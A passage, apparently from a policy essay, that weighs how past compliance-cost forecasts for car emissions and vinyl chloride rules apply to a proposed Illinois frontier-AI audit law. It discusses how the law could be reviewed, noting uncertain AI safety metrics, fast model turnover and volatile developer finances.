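| Covered companies still training frontier models at end of 2030 | Half or fewer | All that would have continued anyway |

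The legislature could review the law in early 2031 and require companies to submit their auditors' invoices and records of staff time. The invoices would be the better evidence, since a company that had predicted 20,000 hours could make its prediction come true by assigning too many people to the audit. It would be harder to estimate what would have happened without the law, because it will probably cover most frontier developers and leave hardly any to compare them with. The predictions should therefore name other events, such as a fall in investment or a merger, that could make a company stop.

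### Where the older cases stop helping

Car, chemical and textile companies have often found cheaper ways to comply with regulation than they predicted. Their record is a less reliable guide to AI for several reasons, not all of which favor the same side.

EPA could measure exhaust in grams per mile, and OSHA could measure vinyl chloride in parts per million. No comparable unit exists for the safety of an AI model. Developers may therefore find cheap ways to satisfy an auditor without improving safety, so low compliance costs would be less reassuring than they were for PVC plants. Compliance could also cost more than necessary if developers are unsure what an auditor will accept.

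The older rules also left time to learn. American cars took about ten years to meet the original limits on carbon monoxide, and the companies sold much the same product throughout. But AI developers replace their leading models within months. By the time Illinois publishes its first audits, both the thresholds and the evidence on costs from 2026 may be out of date.

A carmaker could recall a car if its catalytic converter failed, but a developer can't recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Regulators also may not be able to wait for accidents before deciding which rules they need. These are reasons to act earlier than EPA did, but the evidence will be weaker then, and mistakes about cost more likely.

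AI developers' finances are also harder to predict than foundries'. A foundry's revenue in one year predicted the next year's fairly well, while Anthropic's grew about twelvefold in a year. An audit whose cost looks trivial beside $68 billion in revenue would still look trivial if revenue fell by half. But a developer committed to years of spending on data centers could fail after a modest loss of investor confidence, and neither of OSHA's thresholds would reflect that risk.

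The heads of Ford, Chrysler and GM all opposed the rules they faced, whereas Amodei is asking for stricter ones. His support is evidence that a leading developer expects to survive audits. It may also reflect an advantage over competitors that would find audits harder to afford, so officials should ask to see those competitors' accounts as well.
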